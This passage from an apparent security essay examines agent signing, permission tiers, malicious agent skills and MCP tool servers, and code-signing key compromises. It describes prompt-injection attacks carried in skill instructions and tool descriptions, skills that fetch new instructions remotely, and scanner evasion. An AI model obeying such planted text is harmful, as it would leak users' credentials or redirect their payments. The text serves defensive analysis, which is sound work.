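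The phone's checks also identify who is making a request, but not whose idea it was. In Google's recipe example, an agent that obeyed a prompt injection in Lisa's email could still pass every check. Android keeps records of AppFunctions calls for seven days, according to utzcoz, and an entry can include a note on whether the call came from a user's request, a schedule or something else. The agent supplies this note, so an agent that had mistaken Lisa's text for part of the user's request would presumably record the call as the user's.

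This complicates the argument that a signature makes somebody accountable. The maker of a calculator can reasonably answer for what it does, because the maker decided what it does. For Gemini's control of apps, Android Authority found a warning in Google's code in which Google asks users to supervise Gemini closely and tells them, "You're responsible for what it does on your behalf". Close supervision conflicts with the system's main attraction, which is that it works in the background. The signer's approval saves users little effort if they have to watch the agent anyway, but if they don't watch, nobody may notice when it reads something that changes its plans.

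## Skills and tools that a trusted agent loads

An agent's permission tier depends on who signed the agent, but agents also load material from people the platform has never checked. For example, an allowlisted travel agent might be allowed to read the user's mail and pay for tickets up to $500. The user wants it to track her loyalty points, so she installs a skill from a public marketplace. The skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, called `SKILL.md`, and perhaps some scripts. The agent reads the instructions when they seem relevant and runs the scripts itself. The skill can typically use all of the agent's permissions, even though its author has no permission tier.

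According to the security company Snyk (2026), a skill on the open-source agent OpenClaw inherits access to the command line, the user's files, stored credentials, the ability to send messages from the user's accounts, and a memory that lasts between sessions. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, attributes the problem to the lack of isolation between a skill's logic and the agent's authority. A malicious skill doesn't have to exploit a software flaw, because it can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to, and the airline would see a request from an allowlisted agent.

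Tool servers raise a similar problem. These programs offer functions to agents, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP has no central permission service like Android's. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), each server's developer therefore decides what to check. Some servers check nothing. Many authorise access once and save the result for that server and resource, without recording which agent it was for. If the travel agent logs in to such a server, an unsigned agent that connects later could use the same login.

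### Why skills are hard to review

Suppose a skill contains the line "send a copy of every receipt to this address". The line is useful if the address belongs to the user's accountant and harmful if it belongs to a thief. A reviewer who reads only the skill can't tell whose address it is. The skill may also contain no code to inspect, because the agent already has a tool for sending mail.

Any part of a skill can contain harmful content. *MalSkillBench* (2026) distinguishes between scripts, instructions, and metadata, such as a description written to make the agent choose that skill over others.

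Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, labelled 632 vulnerabilities in 157 malicious skills. They found 84.2% of them in `SKILL.md` and only 8.5% in code files. Many of the attacks still used programs, but the harmful program was often missing from the package because the most common technique, with 159 instances, was to download and run a script from elsewhere. Another 16 skills, which come closest to malware made only of prose, tried to override the agent's instructions without using this technique.

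Some skills can also change after a review. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a skill that told each agent to check for a new version every few hours and replace its instructions. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, point out that Moltbook's operator could have used this to take control of all 1.5 million users' agents. They found that 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, had content that depended on outside addresses, as did 21% of the skills they confirmed as malicious.

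### What the marketplace audits found

In early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub. Snyk found no code signing, no security review and no sandbox by default.

Koi (2026), another security company, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills were presented as tools for tasks like summarising videos or tracking cryptocurrency wallets. Their professional-looking documentation listed a "prerequisite" to install first, which was malware that stole passwords, keys and wallets. The Mac version of the malware had no Apple developer certificate. Two of the other six skills had a backdoor hidden in code that otherwise seemed to work. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

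Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work at Snyk, published their audit on 5 February. They ran automated detectors on 3,984 skills, using both fixed rules and language models, and then reviewed some of the flagged skills by hand. They reported three different results:

- 1,467 skills (36.8%) had at least one security flaw of any severity.
- 534 skills (13.4%) had at least one critical flaw, meaning that a detector had found signs of prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download.
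- 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious, as confirmed by a person. Eight of these were still available when the audit came out.

Snyk's headline, "1467 Malicious Payloads", is wrong by the audit's own figures. A flawed skill isn't necessarily malicious. It might contain a password its author forgot to remove, or read web pages that anyone can edit, which the loyalty skill might have to do to work. The team confirmed 76 malicious cases, but this is a minimum because they did not have time to review every flagged skill. Snyk's announcement also said 10.9% of ClawHub skills had exposed secrets, while the technical report gives 0.7%. The 10.9% is the report's figure for suspicious downloads, so someone probably copied the wrong row.

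Larger studies found much lower rates. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned seven registries, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned three marketplaces.

| Study | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mainly on ClawHub | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two directories | 157 | 0.16% |
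| *MalSkills* | 150,108 in seven registries | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 in three marketplaces | 82 that concealed their purpose | 0.06% |

These percentages measure different things. Koi's rate comes from one marketplace that had almost no controls and was under attack. Liu and colleagues studied directories that index public code and applied a demanding test. They selected 4,287 suspicious skills, ran them in containers with fake credentials, and confirmed a skill as malicious only if two reviewers agreed. Each run lasted at most a minute. When they rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 93% contained triggers that had not activated in that time, so the true number could be much higher.

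A few publishers produced many of the malicious skills found in these studies. Liu and colleagues traced 54% of the malicious skills they found to a single actor. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites the security team Antiy CERT, which attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub to twelve accounts, including 677 to one account. Eleven days after Antiy reached this total, Koi reported 824, so the two evidently counted differently.

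### How NVIDIA signs a skill

A signature can at least show that a skill hasn't changed since its publisher released it. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a detached signature, a separate file named `skill.oms.sig` in the skill's main folder. The signature covers everything else in the folder, including the instructions, scripts and reference documents.

1. The publisher scans the whole folder, deals with the findings and completes a card documenting the skill.
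2. It signs the exact folder that it will publish.
3. The user obtains the folder, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, which serves as the trust anchor.
4. A verification program checks the signature against the certificate and compares the installed files with the signed ones.

Let S be the set of signed files, each recorded as a path and a hash, and D the files in the installed folder, leaving out the signature itself. Strict verification succeeds only if

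D = S.

If someone edits a script, its hash in D no longer matches the one in S. If someone adds a file, every signed file is still intact, but strict verification fails, as NVIDIA intends, because D now contains an entry that S does not. An added file can be dangerous because the agent may read it as further instructions, or a signed script may load it. NVIDIA offers an option to ignore unsigned files, which relaxes the condition to S ⊆ D, but recommends strict verification for production releases unless there is a documented reason for an exception.

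A skill's signature, like an agent's, addresses only one of the five ways of doing harm, which is altering the package. NVIDIA acknowledges that signing "does not prove a skill is safe".

The signature also doesn't cover anything the skill downloads later, so a signed skill that fetched its instructions the way Moltbook's did could change its behaviour and still pass verification. NVIDIA tells users to download the certificate from its public skills repository, so anyone able to alter that repository could replace the certificate. Users are safer if they get the certificate once, through a channel they trust, and keep their copy.

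Tool servers need a similar check. *MCP-38* (2026) notes that MCP has no built-in way to verify that a tool has not changed since the user approved it. A server's operator, or an intruder, could rewrite a tool's description weeks later, and the agent would read the new text. The paper recommends signed descriptions and fixed versions. Zhou's certificates, which contain a hash of the tool list, are one way to detect such changes.

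### Skill scanners

Several marketplaces now scan skills automatically. Snyk's *Securing the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) announced a partnership with Vercel, which runs the skill directory skills.sh, to scan skills when people install them. Snyk reported that its critical-level detectors caught 90–100% of confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh.

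The detection rate is weaker evidence than it appears. Snyk's team found its confirmed malicious skills by reviewing those that its detectors had flagged, so the test could not include any malicious skill that all the detectors missed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that the result holds only for their test set and doesn't guarantee security. In March, *MalSkills* reported 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, three registries that all claimed to have security checks.

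In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits built four malicious skills designed to evade scanners. It tried them on ClawHub's two-part scanner, Cisco's open-source scanner and the three scanners connected to skills.sh, including Snyk's, and got malicious skills past every scanner. Three of the four skills took less than an hour in total to devise and build, and the last took a few hours. Trail of Bits contributed stricter checks to Cisco's tool, but one of its attacks still got through.

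Four skills are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the tests show that a determined attacker can keep revising a skill until the scanner accepts it. Scanners may still be useful against careless attackers, such as those behind the hundreds of nearly identical ClawHavoc skills.

Legitimate skills can also look suspicious. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for Office documents include a script that loads extra code into another program to work around a sandbox restriction. Malware might do the same, and a scanner has little evidence besides the skill's own explanation to tell the two apart. Trail of Bits therefore advises organisations to approve skills from known sources, pin their versions and control who can update them. It has an interest in this advice because it maintains a curated collection of skills, but its tests support the advice.

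### Limiting what a skill can do

A platform can choose who may publish skills, or it can limit what a skill may do after the agent loads it:

| Remedy | Effect on a harmful script | Effect on harmful instructions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified publishers | easier to trace and remove | the same | obstacles for honest hobbyists |
| Declared permissions | blocks undeclared access, if the platform enforces the list | little, if the agent can use its other tools | writing and reviewing each list |
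| Separate sandbox per skill | keeps the script away from the agent's files and logins | little, unless a separate model session reads them | start-up time and extra model calls |
| Only permissions that skill and agent share | keeps the script within both sets | also restricts the agent's other tools | some honest combinations stop working |

Verifying publishers' identities would have made the ClawHub campaign harder. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that nobody could distinguish the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance. Verification would not have changed that, but the attackers would have needed twelve identities that passed the check. Blocking one of them could have removed 677 skills for good, whereas a blocked publisher on ClawHub could return with another week-old account.

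The evidence for curation is less clear. Snyk's critical detectors flagged none of the top 100 skills on skills.sh, while one of them flagged 10.9% of skills on ClawHub. But this compares the most popular skills on one site with all the skills on another. Popularity isn't a reliable sign of safety either, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw malicious skills with many downloads and note that publishers can inflate download counts.

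*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the combination of declared permissions and separate sandboxes for tool servers. Each server has a manifest file, modelled on Android's, that lists the general capabilities it needs. The user then limits each capability to a specific resource, such as one folder or web address. Each server runs in its own container, which blocks all other access.

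Language models wrote manifests for 296 popular servers from the servers' source code. Outgoing network access appeared in 83.1% of the manifests and reading files in 74.1%, so at least 57% of the servers had both permissions, which are enough to leak a file. A manifest that listed only these general categories would offer little protection, because the specific folder and address matter more.

The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on only 21 manifests, of which developers accepted 17 and rejected 4. Bühler and colleagues had sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, but 71 got no reply and 4 were still under discussion. In a separate check of 48 servers, the generated manifest matched a handwritten one exactly in 28 cases. Most of the differences were missing capabilities, which would stop a legitimate server from working but would not give a malicious one extra access.

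The team also tested the containers on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The containers blocked the attacks from eight servers, failed against five, and stopped only some of the attacks from the remaining server, which combined several kinds of attack. The team wrote or checked the manifests and gave consent in the user's place, so an ordinary user might do worse. The containers added less than a millisecond to each operation and only a few tenths of a second at start-up.

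In one of the failures, a server that only provides the time had a description containing instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. Both servers stayed within their permissions, since the payment server was allowed to make transfers.

Skills are even more exposed to this problem because they consist mainly of instructions. A container can confine the loyalty skill's scripts, but the skill's text still goes to a model that can use the mail and payment tools. The platform could instead run the skill in a separate model session that has only the skill's permissions. The main agent should then accept only a result in a fixed format, such as a number of points, since free text could carry another prompt injection.

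A platform could also apply the intersection rule to skills. If A is the set of operations the agent may perform and K the set allowed to the skill, the agent may perform only

A ∩ K

while the skill is in use. Java's stack inspection restricted chains of callers in the same way. If K contains only a connection to the airline's loyalty site, the skill's instructions can't make the agent forward the user's mail, although the agent may read mail for other tasks.

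The hard part is deciding when the skill is no longer in use. A Java method leaves the call stack when it finishes, but a skill's text stays in the model's context, and it could contain an instruction to wait for the next task before doing something harmful. The restriction would have to last until the platform starts a new session without that text. If the agent loads a second skill in the same session, the intersection shrinks again, and two legitimate skills with no permissions in common would leave the agent unable to act. Running each skill in its own session avoids this, but only if a skill can't write to memory that the sessions share. Snyk advises users who have installed a malicious skill to check the agent's memory files for unauthorised changes.

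## When a trusted signer is compromised

If an attacker can sign software as a trusted developer, the platform gives the attacker's agent that developer's permission tier. The agent starts in the highest tier if the developer is on the platform's allowlist. The attacker therefore doesn't have to rely on another agent's permissions, as someone who writes a malicious skill does.

### Five ways to get a valid signature

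The most direct way for the attacker to release a harmful agent in the allowlisted travel company's name is to steal the company's private key and then sign the agent on his own computer. The makers of Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, signed its drivers with keys from two Taiwanese chip companies (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, *Certified Malware*, 2017). In 2022 Google reported malware validly signed with the platform keys of several Android manufacturers, including Samsung and LG. An app signed with a platform key can ask to run under the operating system's own user ID, which gives it far more access than an ordinary app has.

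An attacker can also change what a company signs without stealing its key. A build process turns source code into a finished package, usually automatically, and signing is one of its last steps. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had tampered with the build process at SolarWinds, which makes network-management software. SolarWinds signed the altered updates with its own key, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them.

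Attackers can also deceive a certification authority. In 2001 Verisign issued two certificates in Microsoft's name to someone who falsely claimed to work there. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal business that had been signing other people's malware since at least May 2025. The business very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the checks for Microsoft's own signing service, and it created over a thousand certificates. Customers paid thousands of dollars, uploaded a file and got it back with a valid signature. One group ordered fake installers for Microsoft Teams and advertised them to people searching for the real program. The installers opened a backdoor, and in some cases ransomware followed. This trade existed by 2018, when *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues) investigated four leading vendors of Windows certificates.

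A fraudulent certificate usually gets its holder only the tier for verified developers, because the name on it isn't on an allowlist. The holder would reach the top tier if the certificate carried an allowlisted company's name and the platform compared only names. Android's known-signer lists avoid this because they compare certificate hashes instead.

The attacker might instead take over the company's account at an app store or an online signing service. If the store signs packages itself, or if the account can request signatures, the attacker doesn't need to obtain the key. If the developer keeps the key elsewhere and the platform requires the same key for every update, the account alone isn't enough to release an update.

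Finally, the attacker might be an employee of the company who is allowed to release software. He can add harmful code and send it through the normal process, so there is no break-in to discover.

The platform's check, Verify(*pk*, H(*m′*), *s*), returns true in all five cases because the right key signed exactly the bytes that arrived. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirms this for Windows. Whether the attacker has stolen a key or tricked a certificate authority, Windows shows the user a verified developer and no warning, just as it does for legitimate software.

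### OpenAI's two rotations in 2026

Attacks on third-party software put OpenAI's signing keys at risk twice within six weeks. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes the first case.

On 31 March 2026, an attacker was circulating a malicious version of Axios, a software library that many developers use. OpenAI signed its Mac apps with an automated workflow on GitHub Actions, a service for automating software tasks. The workflow downloaded and ran the malicious version, 1.14.1. It had access to the certificate and other material for signing ChatGPT's desktop app, the coding agent Codex, Codex's command-line tool and the browser Atlas.

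OpenAI traced this to a configuration mistake. The workflow referred to one of its components by a floating tag, which can later point to a different version, instead of by the hash of one exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages, so it would accept one that had been public for only minutes.

OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not get the certificate, based on when the malicious code ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. The company treated it as compromised anyway. By 10 April it had hired an outside investigator, released new versions of its apps under a new certificate, and told users to update by 8 May, when it would fully revoke the old certificate.

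In the meantime, OpenAI relied on notarization. A developer who distributes a Mac app outside Apple's store sends the signed app to Apple, which scans it for malware and records its approval. By default, macOS blocks a downloaded app that lacks this approval. OpenAI and Apple stopped all new notarization under the old certificate, so a thief who signed a fake ChatGPT app could not have had it notarized. Copies of the real apps kept working because Apple had already notarized them.

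The block did not protect users who overrode the macOS warning. It also could not undo any notarization a thief might have obtained between 31 March and the start of the block, so OpenAI reviewed every notarization under the old certificate. OpenAI recognised all of them and found no malware signed in its name.

OpenAI delayed revoking the certificate because revocation can also block legitimate copies of an app. From 8 May, macOS would block new downloads and first launches of any app signed with the old certificate. OpenAI therefore gave users about a month to update and promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

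Three days after that deadline, attackers compromised TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists the three weaknesses they combined:

1. GitHub Actions can run jobs on changes that strangers propose to a project. One of TanStack's jobs gave such a proposal too much trust, and the attackers' code ran inside it.
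2. This code put poisoned files into a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse, including jobs with more authority.
3. On a machine running one of those jobs, the attackers' code read a token from memory. The token identified TanStack's release process to npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages.

The attackers then published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. They had not altered TanStack's release workflow, and npm accepted the packages as coming from a trusted publisher. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) notes that the packages exposed developers and automated build systems to credential theft.

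OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employees' computers, reached some of the internal code repositories those employees could access, and took a limited number of credentials. Those repositories held signing certificates for OpenAI's products. OpenAI again found no misuse. It stopped new notarization and began re-signing all its apps.

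| | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the attack | 31 March | 11 May |
| OpenAI's public account | 10 April | 13 May |
| Signing material at risk | Mac apps | Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps |
| Until full revocation | no new notarization of Mac apps | the same |
| Date set for full revocation | 8 May | 12 June |
| Days from attack to that date | 38 | 32 |

After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun phasing in a minimum age for new packages and other controls, but these two computers didn't have them yet. OpenAI's April post lists version 1.2026.051 of ChatGPT's desktop app as the first under the replacement Mac certificate, and its May post lists version 1.2026.118 as the last under the certificate it was now withdrawing. The replacement had therefore been in use for at most a few weeks before it, too, was exposed.

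The two OpenAI cases are good evidence that a well-funded agent developer can come close to losing its keys through software it did not write. OpenAI reported no harm to users, but nearly everything public about the cases comes from OpenAI itself.

### How much malware has a valid signature

Most measurements come from Windows, and the best-known ones are old. The 2017 study by Kim and colleagues began with antivirus reports from 10.9 million computers. About one in 67 of the detected files carried a signature. The researchers removed adware and similar unwanted programs, then looked up the rest on VirusTotal, which runs a file through dozens of antivirus programs. They kept only files that at least 20 of those programs flagged, which left 325 that were clearly malware. In 136 of these, the signature was malformed, usually because somebody had copied it from another program. The other 189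 had correct signatures, from 111 certificates.

The team inferred how attackers had obtained each certificate by checking what else it had been used to sign. A certificate used to sign both legitimate programs and malware probably belonged to a real company that had lost control of it, while a criminal had probably directly obtained one used only for malware. By this test, thieves had compromised 72 of the certificates, and certificate authorities had issued 27 to impostors or shell companies.

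Three more had signed a virus called Induc, which infected the compiler for the Delphi programming language. Developers with an infected compiler unknowingly built the virus into their programs, then signed and released them. The researchers found Induc on 93,016 computers, of which only 180 belonged to Delphi developers.

Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates. They had revoked 80% of those issued to shell companies but 15.3% of the stolen ones, perhaps because revoking a real company's certificate also harms its customers.

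A year later, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, measured how long revocation took. They downloaded 215 revocation lists every day from April to September 2017 to see when each certificate appeared, and matched 254 newly revoked certificates to malware on VirusTotal. The certificates were revoked between one and 1,553 days after the malware was first detected. The mean delay was 171.4 days and the median 38, although industry rules called for revocation within seven days of a report. They left out certificates that nobody had revoked, so the true exposure was longer.

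The team also estimated how many bad certificates nobody had noticed, with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If one source of data contains *n*₁ certificates that have signed malware, a second contains *n*₂, and *p* appear in both, the total is about

N = *n*₁*n*₂ / *p*.

On average, the two sources together had seen about 36.5% of the estimated total. Security companies share their findings, which increases the overlap between the sources and makes the estimated total too low, so the researchers treat it as a minimum.

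Zhao and colleagues have much more recent data on over 3.2 million signed malicious files, collected up to October 2024. The signature check stops most of the crude attempts, since about 1.09 million of the roughly 1.33 million malware files in the collection had signatures that were invalid or that Windows did not recognise. But 228,206 had signatures from certificates that recognised authorities had issued. Authorities had revoked 2,072 of these 11,797 certificates, or 17.6%.

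The corresponding figure from 2017 is 24.3%, but this doesn't show that authorities have become worse, because the older sample was tiny and required 20 antivirus programs to agree, while the newer one required three. Zhao and colleagues also found that revocations were most common among certificates issued after 2019. It is harder to tell from their data how attackers obtain certificates today, because the classification depended on the reason an authority gave for a revocation, and over 95% of the certificates remained unclassified.

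Malware signed with a stolen key took the longest to detect, with an average of 66 days between signing and first detection on VirusTotal, compared with 25 days for malware signed under a stolen identity. The owners of most of the stolen certificates kept using them to sign legitimate programs after the theft, so they evidently hadn't noticed it.

None of these studies estimates how likely a company is to lose control of its key in a given year. Such an estimate would require knowing how many companies sign software and how many thefts go unnoticed.

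### Why tiers concentrate the risk

Suppose a platform gives its top tier to 200 signers, and each has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year. This rate is an assumption, not a measurement. If the compromises are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If each signer has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one of 20 signers is compromised is about 10%. With 200 signers, it is about 18% at a rate of 0.1% per signer and about 87% at a rate of 1%. Compromising any one of the 200 gives an attacker the same permissions.

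Real compromises are correlated. The TanStack attack hit both OpenAI and the monitoring company Grafana Labs, which published *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. Suppose the 200 signers form 20 groups of ten, and each group shares a library whose corruption compromises all ten. The chance of any compromise in a year falls to about 10%, but when one happens, the platform has to deal with ten bad signers at once. The expected number of compromised signers is still one a year (200 × 0.005), because clustering doesn't change each signer's 0.5% yearly chance of compromise.

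The harm from one compromised signer depends on how many people run its software (reach), what the software can do on each machine (access), and how long this lasts. As a rough model,

damage = reach × access × time until revocation.

Suppose the travel agent has 10,000 users and may spend up to $50 a day for each of them without asking. If a thief signs an update and keeps this power for 38 days, the median delay in the 2018 study, he can spend at most 10,000 × $50 × 38, or $19 million.

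| What changes | Reach | Access per day | Days | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 users | $50 | 38 | $19 million |
| Fewer users get the update | 1,000 users | $50 | 38 | $1.9 million |
| Lower spending limit | 10,000 users | $5 | 38 | $1.9 million |
| Revocation within a week | 10,000 users | $50 | 7 | $3.5 million |
| Revocation at the mean delay | 10,000 users | $50 | 171 | $85.5 million |
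| First three improvements together | 1,000 users | $5 | 7 | $35,000 |

These are upper limits, because banks and users would notice long before the thief reached them, and not every user would install the update on the first day.

The model fits spending better than data theft. A malicious update may copy a whole mailbox in its first few minutes, and revoking the certificate a day later doesn't undo the theft. The harm from data theft depends much more on reach and access than on the speed of revocation, though revocation still protects people who haven't yet installed the update.

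Platforms are also likely to give their widest permissions to well-known companies, which tend to have the most users. Suppose one of 200 signers has a million users and ten units of access on each machine, while the others each have 1,000 users and one unit of access. If all are equally likely to be compromised, and revocation takes equally long, the large signer accounts for 98% of the expected damage. It may well guard its key better than the small signers do, but it would have to be about 50 times less likely than each of them to lose control of its key to bring its share down to half. Attackers will also spend more effort on the signer that offers the most.

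### Protecting the key and the build

A signer can keep its key in a hardware security module, a device that computes signatures internally and never releases the key. An attacker who breaks into the company's systems can't copy the key, and he can no longer sign once the company removes his access. Until then, he may be able to send the device his own package, and the device will sign it. If he has corrupted the build process, the company's own staff will send the package for him. The device also doesn't help against a fraudulently obtained certificate, because the key belongs to the fraudster.

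Rules about storing keys in hardware also take time to work. Microsoft announced that, from February 2017, certification authorities would have to follow guidelines that included storing keys in hardware. When Kim and colleagues surveyed the ten largest authorities, only one was following the guidelines. Zhao and colleagues count the hardware standard among the notable improvements since then. Yet in May 2026 OpenAI still had signing certificates in code repositories that two employees' computers could access.

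Requiring several people to approve each release is the main protection against an insider or a hijacked account. If an attacker independently has a 0.5% chance of controlling each of two approvers in a given year, the chance of controlling both is one in 40,000. In practice, the approvers probably use the same office network and look at the same test results, so they aren't independent. If the build process replaces the code after the tests, both will approve a package that neither has examined. A second approver also delays urgent security fixes.

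Kim and colleagues proposed that signing tools record every signature, so that a certificate's owner can look for ones it did not make. Five of the eight publishers that replied to them about apparently stolen certificates had not known of the abuse. A public log would let outsiders check as well, but platforms would have to refuse any signature missing from it, because a thief would otherwise sign without recording it. OpenAI did a private version of this check when it reviewed its notarizations, which worked because it knew which releases to expect. A log would not have exposed the altered SolarWinds updates, because SolarWinds meant to release those updates and would have expected their signatures. Nor would it help when the certificate belongs to a shell company, whose owner has no reason to report his own signatures.

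Reproducible builds address the corrupted build process. Developers arrange the process so that the same source code always produces the same bytes, and an independent party then builds the package on a separate machine. If B₁ and B₂ are the two build processes and *c* is the source code, the platform accepts the release only if

H(B₁(*c*)) = H(B₂(*c*)).

An intruder would have to corrupt both machines in the same way. Induc could do that if both used an infected compiler. If the source code lists a malicious library as a dependency, such as the bad version of Axios, the library ends up in both packages and the hashes still match. The independent builder also needs the source code, which many companies keep secret, and can't reproduce a model that runs in a data centre.

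A simpler precaution is to wait. If a developer refuses packages less than a few days old, other people have time to discover that one is malicious. A platform can do the same with agents by releasing each update to 1% of users first, which in the example above cuts the initial reach from 10,000 people to 100. However, most users then also wait longer for security fixes.

### Revoking trust

Certificates that expire within days may still need to be revoked. Microsoft had to revoke over a thousand of Fox Tempest's certificates, even though they lasted only 72 hours.

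When a developer signs a Windows program, an independent authority can certify the date through trusted timestamping, and Windows then accepts the signature even after the certificate expires. Without this, honest programs would stop working when their developers' certificates ran out. But Windows also keeps accepting timestamped malware that was signed while a three-day certificate was valid. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can sign programs, but it doesn't invalidate what he has already signed. It also does little against a fraudster who can apply for another certificate. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), the operators kept adapting as the company closed their accounts and revoked their certificates.

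An agent platform could require a fresh signature on each agent every week and stop any agent that lacked one, since most agents need an internet connection anyway. But users would also lose access to agents whose honest developers had gone out of business or on holiday.

When an authority does revoke a certificate, it must also choose the date from which the revocation takes effect. Let *t* be the certified signing time of a program and *r* that date. Windows continues to accept the program if

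*t* < *r*.

A hard revocation sets the revocation date *r* to the day the authority issued the certificate, which invalidates everything the key ever signed, including the company's legitimate software. A soft revocation sets *r* later, ideally just before the thief's first signature. Software the company signed before that date stays valid, but so does any malware the thief signed before then. In Stuxnet's case, the authority set *r* to the date the malware was signed, which also invalidated legitimate programs the company had signed afterwards.

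Certificate authorities often set the wrong revocation date. Zhao and colleagues could check the date for 1,354 revoked certificates and found that it was too late for 322 of them. As a result, the signatures on 2,792 malicious files remained valid after revocation.

Some certificates can't be revoked. A certificate authority has to sign its revocation lists, and Windows by default expects the signature to come from the intermediate certificate that issued the certificate being revoked. When the intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy that certificate's key, and then it can't revoke anything issued under it. Of 9,725 unrevoked certificates that had signed malware, 3,789 met the conditions for this problem.

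A platform with its own allowlist avoids both the expired intermediate and the wait for an outside authority. Google, for example, can remotely update the list of agents allowed to call AppFunctions. This speed makes mistakes more harmful, because removing a popular signer could stop millions of legitimate agents mid-task. OpenAI's interim measure suggests a way to limit this harm. The platform lists the hashes of releases that the signer confirms are its own, and immediately blocks everything else with that signature. Legitimate copies keep running while the signer changes keys. This can fail if the attacker corrupted the build process, because the signer may then confirm a bad release as its own.

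Revocation also has to apply to agents already running. Full revocation of OpenAI's certificates was due to block new downloads and first launches, but that would do little to stop an agent that started the day before and is still logged in to the user's mailbox. To stop such an agent, the platform must end its process and have the services it uses cancel its tokens.

### Confining the top tier

All these measures leave a period in which a harmful agent has a valid signature and nobody knows it. During that period, the sandbox and the user's own limits do most of the work. The permitted operations are still

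A = R ∩ T(*s*) ∩ U ∩ E.

The attacker writes the package, so he controls R, and the stolen signature gives him T(*s*). Neither changes the sandbox's limits, E, or the user's grant, U. In the earlier travel example, he still could not send mail as the user or open the password store, even though the allowlisted tier permitted both.

An attacker who steals a trusted signer's key inherits what the user granted to the honest agent. On Android, for example, a malicious update signed with the stolen key would start with the old version's data and permissions. A platform could cancel standing permissions when an update asks for more than the last version did, but this would not stop an attacker who needs only the existing permissions. A cap on total spending would stop him, as would requiring the user to confirm any payment to a new recipient. Both safeguards apply even if nobody has detected the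 theft.

Even agents in the top tier need limits that the platform sets regardless of who signed them. If a platform removes the sandbox for its most trusted signers, as Java 1.1 did, anyone who steals one of their keys can control the machine. Android's platform keys had a similar weakness. A platform owner can avoid giving outside developers that much power, but its own key usually signs the sandbox too, so neither identity checks nor the sandbox can restrain someone who steals that key.

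## Whether a known signer is a reason to trust an agent's behaviour

Suppose nobody has stolen the travel company's key, and the agent on the user's laptop is exactly the package the company meant to release. The argument for giving this agent a higher tier has three premises:

1. Known signers are less likely to release hostile software, because victims can trace and sue them and platforms can block them.
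2. Software from known signers is therefore less likely to do harm.
3. The benefit of giving that software broader access outweighs the harm that remains.

An honest author is a good reason to trust an ordinary program, but a weaker reason to trust an agent, whose actions also depend on what it reads. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the identity systems now being built for agents will let a website identify who is requesting access, but not determine whether to grant it.

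### Which signers have something to lose

The premise about hostile software depends on deterrence. Let *g* be what a hostile author expects to gain from a harmful release, *d* the chance that investigators identify him, and *L* what he would then lose. He loses on average if

*dL* > *g*.

If a travel company worth $100 million had a 10% chance of being exposed and ruined for stealing, it would have to steal more than $10 million to come out ahead. A customer of Fox Tempest, the signing service for criminals, risked little more than the few thousand dollars he had paid, because the certificate was in somebody else's name. A known signer is therefore a good reason to trust an agent's behaviour if the signer has a business to protect, but a much weaker one if the signer has merely passed a name check.

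The size of the effect is unknown. The studies of signed malware in the previous section counted malicious files and certificates. They did not compare the share of established companies that release hostile software with the share of newcomers that do.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The step from an honest author to harmless software failed long before AI agents existed. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977, when he worked with the systems of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. One program on the system was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. It wrote to two files:

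- The user could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
- The compiler also recorded which features of the programming language people used, in a statistics file in a system directory called SYSX.

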